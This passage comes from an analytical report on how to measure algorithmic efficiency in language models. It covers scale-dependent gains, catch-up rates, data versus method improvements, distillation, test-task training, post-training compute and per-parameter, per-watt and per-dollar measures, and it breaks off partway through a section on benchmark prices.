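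Those figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version carried the extrapolation to 2025, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses it to compare efficiency gains at growing and fixed amounts of training compute. Along the growing compute frontier, efficiency rose 21,400x, doubling about every 7 months. For someone who kept training with 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. The revised paper suggests a gain of only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32x that chips would gain in ten years under Moore's law.

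The total is very uncertain. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho also objects to extrapolating across five powers of ten, since the pattern of scale dependence could change over that range. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grew within the tested range is more certain than any figure for 2023.

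### One multiplier is not enough

If gains depend on scale, a statement such as "this method is worth 5x" is incomplete without the scale at which it holds. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function, f(C). Training with the new method on C / f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as the old method on C FLOP. A compute multiplier is the value of f at one particular C.

The measured rate also depends on which old method is used for comparison. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and change nothing else, the models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs keeps widening. Relative to ordinary Transformers, their efficiency stays at a constant 2x. An analyst who compared against LSTMs could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in a period with no new algorithms.

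This is also a problem for effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date. With compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. If compute stopped growing, any part of the 3x efficiency gain that came from scaling up older inventions would stop too.

Tests on small models can miss the most valuable methods. A method that had the same scaling exponents as the Transformer and only matched the old design at 10^16 FLOP would be about 170x more compute-efficient than that design at 10^24. A developer that tested it only at the smaller scale would probably drop it. Mixture-of-experts designs may be a real example. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a fixed 2x gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10^20. In both studies, the advantage grows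 with compute.

Small tests can also overstate how much a change will help at larger scale. According to another study Forethought cites, filtering out low-quality text helps small training runs, but with enough compute it is better not to filter at all. Repeating each test at several sizes, as Microsoft AI does with its scaling ladder, helps with both errors, though developers still have to extrapolate to the final size.

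### Why catch-up estimates are higher

For people worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities, a more practical question is how soon others can match a model's capabilities with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this catch-up progress. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a threshold every five points. For each threshold, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. Across thresholds, the compute needed falls by a median of 16x a year. Weighting each threshold by how informative he judged it to be gives an average of 57x, which the title rounds up to 60x.

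Catch-up should be faster for several reasons. A developer that is catching up can train on the leading model's outputs and already knows that the goal is achievable. Scher's scores include gains from post-training, which the eight-month estimate leaves out. They also include reasoning models at their highest effort, without counting the extra inference compute. Newer models have probably had more training aimed at these benchmarks.

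The method is also sensitive to undercounted compute. Early versions of the analysis gave rates as high as 200x, before Scher corrected a few compute estimates.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the results depended largely on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for weak methods by using a lot of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient in comparison. Shah suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like these and with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

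When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. He also pointed to three thresholds that neither model affects, where the rates were between 16x and 26x. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, but he still considered the method unreliable because the rates at individual thresholds ranged from 2x to about 30,000x.

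The highest of those shows how such estimates can go wrong. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach its threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, but nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. Ho gives a similar example in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction to a full year would give a 244-million-fold gain.

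The median, 16x, is a better summary than 60x because it avoids most of this problem. Shah agreed with Scher that 3x is too low for catch-up, and their forecasts were fairly close. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall 20x in the year to September 2026, and Shah expected about 13x.

### Better data or better algorithms?

Rates this high raise the question of what has improved. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. But Ho points out that their designs are not that different.

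In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that the missing factor is training data. He writes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of machine-generated math, code and exam-style questions, which are much closer to benchmark tasks. Leading companies also pay specialists to write questions and worked answers. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence, but he proposes testing the idea by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute, to see which change matters more.

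For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement.

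Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44x, but when Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year. Separate gains also overstated the combined gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

The annual rate of 1.57x is far below the other estimates, partly because of what the experiment left out. It had no post-training, synthetic data or newly written expert material, and its models were too small to benefit from methods that help only at scale. The result for data may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model can learn only some of its training data, while a large one can learn nearly all of it. A different benchmark could also change the result. Models trained on the Pile, one of the datasets tested, did badly, perhaps because its legal opinions, patents and code were little help with everyday multiple-choice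 questions.

According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold reduction. The post guesses that this consists of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8x from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP required. Together they make 40x in seven years, or about 1.7x a year, close to what Patel and Han measured. The split is a guess, but even the full 600-fold reduction is only about 2.5x a year, well below 10x.

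The source of an efficiency gain matters to a risk assessor because it affects who can copy the gain. Anyone can use a published architecture. A competitor without access to a private collection of expert-written problems might still recover some of its value by training on the finished model's answers. Gains from data may also be narrower, since material chosen to improve exam answers may not help with other tasks.

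### Which rate to use

Epoch AI's latest estimate comes from Ho's February 2026 newsletter, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists nothing newer on the rate. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10x a year, counting all training including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. He presents this as a personal judgment that might change from day to day. His estimate exceeds 3x partly because of reasoning models, which gave a roughly 10x gain on some science and math benchmarks, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis.

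| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pretraining of small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.65x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions at the growing frontier, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
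| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best b | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgment) | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) | 2x to 30,000x at single thresholds |

The ranges represent different things. The range for Gundlach and colleagues converts their 485x and 35,860x figures into annual rates over 11 years. The range for Dwarkesh Podcast covers only chance variation in one experiment. Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain from shared progress is equivalent to roughly 3x a year.

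Company insiders have better data but publish little of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year. Among policy documents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses 2x to 6x, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses 3x to 60x.

The rate may also be changing as AI systems take over more of the research, but there is no clear public evidence of this yet. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, looked at nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, two long-running contests to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible. AI systems contributed to recent records in both, but the pace of improvement had not clearly changed by August 2026, which METR found somewhat puzzling. Any gains that appear only at scale would not show up in such small contests.

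The appropriate rate depends on what is being estimated. Catch-up estimates are relevant to how soon a smaller developer could match today's best model, and it is reasonable to expect the compute needed for that to fall 10x to 20x a year. For what a laboratory could achieve with a fixed, modest amount of compute, the evidence better supports a rate nearer 2x a year.

The expected rate can determine whether a model looks surprising. Suppose a new model needs 12 times less compute than last year's typical model with the same score. If the expected rate is 3x per year, a factor of 4 remains unexplained. At 10x, only a factor of 1.2 remains, and at 20x the model is less efficient than the trend predicts. None of these results would stand out, because ordinary models of the same age differ in efficiency by a factor of about 4.3 (one standard deviation). Two standard deviations is a factor of about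 18 beyond the trend. To reach it, the model would have to use 54 times less compute than last year's if the expected rate is 3x, and 180 times less if it is 10x. An analyst can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing the model with others released at about the same time, since the trend affects them all equally.

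## When does apparent efficiency come from something the measure left out?

Anything that raises a model's score without raising its recorded training compute will look like efficiency. Some omissions can produce an efficiency multiplier of 10 or more even when the training method is no better. The most common are help from a stronger model, training aimed at the test, and computation spent after the main training run. Sometimes the recorded compute figure is wrong.

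### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student may learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, or it may train on text the teacher wrote, known as synthetic data. Either way, the student benefits from the teacher's training, but the rule of six counts only the compute used to train the student.

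Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes an early example, a small model called DistilBERT that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT looks roughly 30 times as efficient as BERT if only its own training is counted. But training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone, and DistilBERT performed slightly worse. Epoch AI notes that a full count would also include the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs.

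Microsoft's models scored as though they had 60 times the compute of a small developer's models, and Mertens and colleagues note that such a developer effect can include the use of teacher models. Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data. The training data for phi-1.5 came to about 27 billion tokens, and *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that only 6 billion of them were not synthetic. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. Phi-4 itself has 14 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text made up 40% of those tokens, and model-written versions of web pages another 15%.

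Phi-4's pretraining took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so we assume it was 10^25 FLOP. We also assume that Phi-4's multiplier equals Microsoft's average of 60.

| Compute charged to Phi-4 | Total FLOP | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pretraining | 8.4 × 10^23 | 60 |
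| Plus generating the synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^24 | 48 |
| Plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 2.05 × 10^24 | 25 |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5 |

The compute used to generate the data hardly affects the adjustment, which depends almost entirely on how much of the teacher's training compute we count toward the student. No share is obviously correct. Counting all of it seems excessive, since OpenAI would have trained GPT-4o anyway, but counting none of it ignores that the method works because of that training.

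Other evidence suggests that synthetic data explains much of Microsoft's advantage. Phi-4 has nearly the same architecture as Phi-3, yet its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.6% to 80.4%, so the improvement came mainly from data and training. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0%, below Phi-3 (7.6%) and GPT-4o (39.4%). In a side experiment, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It beat a Phi-3 model by 12.1 points on a coding test but scored 14.8 points lower on trivia. A generally better training method would probably have raised both scores.

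Nvidia's developer effect is 1.412, almost identical to Microsoft's 1.407. One of Nvidia's models, Minitron 4B, is the end point of the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues report in the compute needed for a modest score. They list its training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, which implies only about 100 billion training tokens for a model with 4 billion parameters. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The listed compute includes that training but omits the original model's, so at least part of the 50-fold fall comes from the omission.

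Distillation is only part of the explanation. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on MATH (80.4% to 74.6%) and on the science benchmark GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%), which a simple copy would be unlikely to do. One likely reason is that Microsoft generated several answers to many of the questions and kept the most common one, and ran synthetic code to check that it worked. The resulting text can be better than what the teacher would write in a single attempt. This is a real improvement in method, but it still requires a capable teacher.

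Synthetic data probably accounts for most of Microsoft's apparent lead among small models, but the evidence is indirect. The clearest test would be to train a version of Phi-4 on only ordinary text with the same compute. Abdin and colleagues compared several data mixtures, but all of them contained synthetic text.

The simplest correction is to leave out distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did when they estimated algorithmic progress. This works only if developers disclose the distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher models but not openly available resources, so it is unclear whether to count a teacher that anyone can download. Because the table's multipliers differ so much, an analyst would do better to report a range than to pick one rule.

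### What is known about distillation by Chinese developers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for companies with little compute to stay competitive: innovating faster, copying the leaders' innovations, and using the leaders' models, for example by training on their outputs. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company has relied on the leaders' models.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because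 it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers worldwide, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

A compute adjustment needs an estimate of how much the models gained. The agencies' account of DeepSeek names the skills it targeted but doesn't estimate the improvement. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, although DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 months before either source came out. The agencies may be referring to later updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available early enough to have helped with the original versions.

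"Billions of tokens" is a small fraction of V3's training data: even ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion total. But small amounts of data can matter a great deal late in training. Microsoft used about 8 billion tokens for Phi-4's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The alleged distillation could therefore have had a large effect on scores while adding almost nothing to the compute count. Until there is better evidence, it is reasonable to treat the efficiency of these companies' models as an upper limit on what their methods alone achieved.

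### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a benchmark score by training on material that resembles the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this "training on the test task" and distinguishes it from cheating. The model never sees the actual questions, but it gets a lot of practice with similar ones. Developers do this when they add question-and-answer data to pretraining or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

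The study covered 56 base models (models without later fine-tuning) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older ones, and 19 points higher on the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests (30 million tokens), and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math examples (200 million tokens). After this training, the newer models no longer led on either benchmark at equal compute.

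Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap artificially. They took the older models with at least as much pretraining compute as the smallest newer one and trained copies of them on the practice data. The copies gained a lead over the originals about as large as the newer models had. Giving both groups more practice removed this lead.

A third experiment changed the answer format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, which compares the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer. When the researchers listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

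Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured progress in efficiency as the area between two curves, which show the best scores at each level of compute for models from before and after November 2023. Giving the models equal practice made that area six times smaller. It also moved models' rankings on GSM8K by 7.7 places on average and mostly removed differences between the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families that had looked like differences in quality. Some of the gains from "better data" described earlier may also come from unequal practice. They point out that the winning dataset in one data-quality competition was built using a popular fine-tuning dataset as a guide to which web pages to keep.

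But the effect is weaker on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark behind the Microsoft figure. Equal practice reduced the newer models' lead there by only 19%, compared with 33% on MATH Level 5, which Mertens and colleagues used only to check their results. Both leads remained statistically significant. The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since most practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Test-task training probably explains some of the spread that Mertens and colleagues found, but this evidence doesn't show that it explains most of the spread.

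Giving models equal practice may also remove a real difference in ability. Six hundred thousand math examples may teach an older model some math as well as the format of the test. If so, the newer models' advantage was real, even though it took little training to acquire.

Phi-4 probably benefited from test-task training too. Microsoft rewrote web passages and book excerpts as exercises, and one stage of post-training included over 130,000 items based on multiple-choice questions. The teacher model wrote much of this material, so it is hard to separate the teacher's effect from that of test-task training.

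Fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before testing is a fairly practical correction for open-weight models. Doing this for all 56 models took about 10,000 GPU hours. It is much harder for closed models. If a developer's advantage comes from private practice data, an outsider may have nothing comparable to give the other models.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that the test questions themselves were in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that models have often seen the tasks in public benchmarks during training. The typical effect on scores is unknown. Most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training and test data, and outsiders can't measure it directly without the training data, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

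Some evidence suggests that contamination matters less than training on the test task. The creators of Hugging Face's leaderboard chose GPQA and a reasoning test called MuSR partly because they thought models were unlikely to have seen the questions. Newer models were still ahead on both at equal compute, but their lead disappeared after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice with other questions. That practice shouldn't have removed a lead that came from memorized answers.

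The best way to correct for memorized answers is to test on new questions. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on American high-school math competitions from November 2024, held after they had finished collecting training data. It outperformed some much larger models, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain its MATH score. But new competition problems resemble old ones, so this test can't rule out an advantage from practice on similar problems.

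### Compute spent after pretraining

Training compute should include post-training, but the usual calculation, 6 × parameters × tokens, often counts only pretraining. The omission used to be small. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act.

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. These models also use more inference compute because they reason at length before each answer.

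OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 at its high setting scored 77%. Denain's trend on that benchmark was about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the 29-point gain looks like 10^(29/12), or about 260 times more compute. Yet Epoch AI guesses that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The gain is smaller on a broader measure, the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4o is at 1.77 and o1-high at 2.28. With their average k of 0.168, that difference is equivalent to e^(0.51 / 0.168), or about 21 times the compute.

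A similar problem could affect measurements of OpenAI's later models. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base. If so, counting only pretraining compute would give all of these models the same total, and every improvement since GPT-4o would look like efficiency.

Recent figures suggest that reinforcement learning takes a substantial but varying share of compute:

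- For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI. The model's score on a 2024 math competition rose from 10% to 71%.
- *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports a share of 17% across one complete set of models, not counting the generation of training data beforehand.
- In experiments described in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters.
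- The coding company Cursor said that it spent more compute on post-training its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source.

The 17% figure is a share of GPU hours. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, perhaps half as well, so its share of FLOP may be closer to 9%. In 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace can't have lasted long, since reasoning training would soon have needed more compute than developers' entire budgets.

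Counting this compute is necessary but changes the result surprisingly little. If reinforcement learning adds a fifth to a model's training compute, including it reduces a multiplier of 21 to about 17. Most of the apparent efficiency in these examples therefore comes from better use of training compute or from extra computation at inference. The comparison of o1 with GPT-4o doesn't separate the two.

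Inference compute is harder to adjust for because the tester can choose how much to allow. The same model can score low with a short time limit and high with a long one, and each score gives a different multiplier. On the 2024 math competitions, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ averaged 124.5 points out of 150, well above most models. But QwQ used four times as many tokens as Phi-4 and has over twice as many parameters, and Abdin and colleagues estimate that its inference compute was about ten times higher. Tools can also raise a model's score without changing its training compute. Epoch AI shows OpenAI's o3 doing significantly better with tools than without them.

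Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that when a model can already solve a task some of the time, extra inference compute often raises its score more efficiently than more reinforcement learning does. But training can also enable a model to do tasks it couldn't do with any amount of inference, so more inference can't always replace training. The article adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

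A fair comparison would report the full training compute and test all models with the same inference budget, or at several budgets. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends dividing the compute for reinforcement learning into the model's attempts, the updates to its parameters, and the running of any model that grades the attempts. Training and inference can still overlap. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference for users from inference that a developer uses to train later models. The second kind belongs in the later model's training compute because it helps produce that model.

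### Errors in the compute estimate

If a developer discloses neither parameters nor training tokens, an outsider usually has to work from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds of training × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training software achieves. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. If a company pretrained a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the total would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 15% utilization and 1.8 × 10^25 at 35%. Even an outsider who knew the hardware and dates exactly would have a range of more than a factor of two, and in practice those details are often guesses too.

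For some models the range is much wider. Epoch AI estimated the compute cost of Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax, at a median of $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Uncertainty about chip prices accounts for some of that roughly tenfold range, but not most of it.

An error in recorded training compute changes the multiplier by the same factor. Suppose a model used 3 × 10^24 FLOP but an analyst records 10^24. With a slope of 0.789, the predicted log-odds will be too low by 0.789 × log₁₀(3), or 0.376, which makes the residual too high by the same amount. Converting this into compute gives 10^(0.376 / 0.789), or 3. The slope cancels out, so a threefold undercount triples the multiplier and a threefold overcount divides it by three.

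A threefold undercount of compute matters little for the overall scaling trend found by Mertens and colleagues, since models at the 95th percentile of compute in their data used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. It matters much more for a claim about a single model, because a model that is really 6 times as efficient as expected would appear 18 times as efficient and reach the threshold of two standard deviations.

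An analyst can't correct an unknown error but can carry the uncertainty through to the result. If the central estimate of a model's multiplier is 10 and its compute could be three times higher or lower than estimated, the multiplier is between about 3 and 30. A claim of unusual efficiency should hold at the lower end of that range.

### Why some false efficiency still matters for risk

A distilled model's dangers don't depend on how much compute was used to train its teacher. Anyone who can download or copy the model gets its abilities without having to train the teacher, so an assessor who lowered its measured capability to account for the teacher's compute would underestimate the threat.

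The same applies to reasoning models, as long as the user can afford the inference. Training on the test task gives a model real ability on similar tasks, though its score may not predict how well it does on other tasks. Phi-4's results on factual questions suggest how large the gap between the two can be. Memorized test answers and errors in the compute figure, by contrast, don't make a model more capable.

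The source of the efficiency matters a lot for forecasting. A successful distilled model shows that its developer had access to a stronger model. That access may not be enough to overtake the teacher. Phi-4, for example, beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on only 2 of the 13 benchmarks that Abdin and colleagues report. The developer could also lose access to the teacher. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies detect suspected distillation and subtly alter their models' responses to make the data less useful. Such measures could slow a developer that depends on a teacher but would do little to stop one with a better training method, which could become much more capable just by obtaining more compute.

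## What do scores per parameter, per dollar and per watt measure?

A developer pays for training compute once, before anyone uses the model. People who run the finished model are limited by their computer's memory, the power the model draws, and the cost of each answer. Researchers have proposed efficiency measures based on each of these limits, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

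### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much capability a model has for its size. They define

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / the model's actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

To find the numerator, the researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and used them to fit a scaling law that predicts the loss on benchmark answers from parameters and training tokens. Models this small mostly guess at random, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve that converts the loss into a score. They then fixed the number of training tokens at 1 trillion, which let them work backward through both formulas from any score to a number of parameters.

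They applied the method to 29 open-weight base models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Meta's Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months, a trend they called the "densing law". A later version covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

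Training compute falls much more slowly than that, because density doesn't account for how long a model was trained. Every reference model is trained on 1 trillion tokens, so if a developer uses 15 trillion, the extra training is counted as efficiency. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and cleaner datasets. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

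The trend also doesn't seem to apply to obscure facts. Better training can help a small model reason like a larger one, but a model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 factual questions. If the densing law applied, scores at a fixed model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Among 100 open-weight models, they rose by 1.6 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

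That paper calls for some caution. Li has said that AI agents generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found an inconsistency in the scoring. Correcting both cut the paper's size estimates for the best closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. But the result about factual recall held up in every check in the post. The post also notes that the densing law was not meant to cover this kind of recall. A small model that reasons well may therefore still lack specialist details, unless it can look them up.

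### Active and total parameters

DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called active parameters, for any one token. The next token may need different experts, so the computer normally keeps all 671 billion in memory. The total parameter count therefore determines how much memory such a model needs, and the active count determines how much arithmetic it does per token.

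A model's density can depend heavily on whether total or active parameters are counted. If DeepSeek V3 scored as well as a 200-billion-parameter reference model, its density would be 0.3 by total parameters and 5.4 by active ones. Total size seems to be the better guide to factual recall. Li found that it explained 67% of the variation among mixture-of-experts models, compared with 41% for active size.

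Even an ordinary model can be efficient per parameter but inefficient per training FLOP. Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests 160 billion training tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, takes about 94 times as much compute.

| | Chinchilla | 8-billion-parameter model | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion | 671 billion |
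| Active parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Memory at 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 4 GB | 336 GB |
| FLOP per token when running | 140 billion | 16 billion | 74 billion |

Training compute is estimated with the rule of six, using active parameters. The last two rows are calculated assuming half a byte of memory per parameter and 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token.

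If the first two models get the same score, the smaller one is almost nine times as efficient per parameter, but it took 22% more compute to train. Under the rule of 20, the smaller model's training compute would have gone to a model of about 77 billion parameters, which would probably score higher but cost nearly ten times as much to run. DeepSeek V3 does about half as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla but needs almost ten times the memory.

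Nvidia's Minitron models may be a real case of such a reversal. Minitron 4B looked exceptionally efficient per training FLOP, partly because the count left out the compute used to train the larger model it came from. Xiao and colleagues found that a related model, which Nvidia cut down from Llama 3.1 8B, had a lower density than the original. They found the same for almost every other compressed model they tested, perhaps because developers hadn't trained the smaller versions for long enough.

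### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, wanted to know how much work could move from data centers to people's own computers. Their measure is

intelligence per watt = average accuracy / average power draw in watts

The study tested over 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million chat and reasoning questions and recorded power draw every 50 milliseconds. A chat answer counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's answer.

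The best local setup of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia workstation card, answered 23.2% of the questions correctly and achieved 0.00079 accuracy per watt. By 2025 the best was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max, with 71.3% correct and 0.0042 accuracy per watt, a 5.3-fold improvement. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt gives the average power, which fell from about 293 watts to 171. The improvement combines a 3.1-fold rise in accuracy and a 1.7-fold fall in power, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit to better models and hardware, respectively.

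Accuracy can't go above 100%, so on these questions better models can raise the measure by at most another factor of 1.4, which is less than the gain from a chip that drew half the power. GPT-OSS-120B also has two and a half times Mixtral's total parameters, and the researchers fitted it into 128 GB of memory, compared with 24 GB for Mixtral. The 5.3-fold gain therefore describes improvement in the best available local setup, not progress at a fixed size.

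A watt is also a rate of energy use, so taking ten times as long to answer at the same power doesn't change a model's accuracy per watt. Dividing accuracy by the total energy per answer, in joules, accounts for the extra time. On that measure the improvement was 18-fold. Models still contributed 3.1-fold, but hardware's contribution rose to 5.9-fold because newer chips finish sooner.

### The price of a fixed score

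Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a given benchmark score falls. They fitted the equation

log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + a × log-odds of score + b × time

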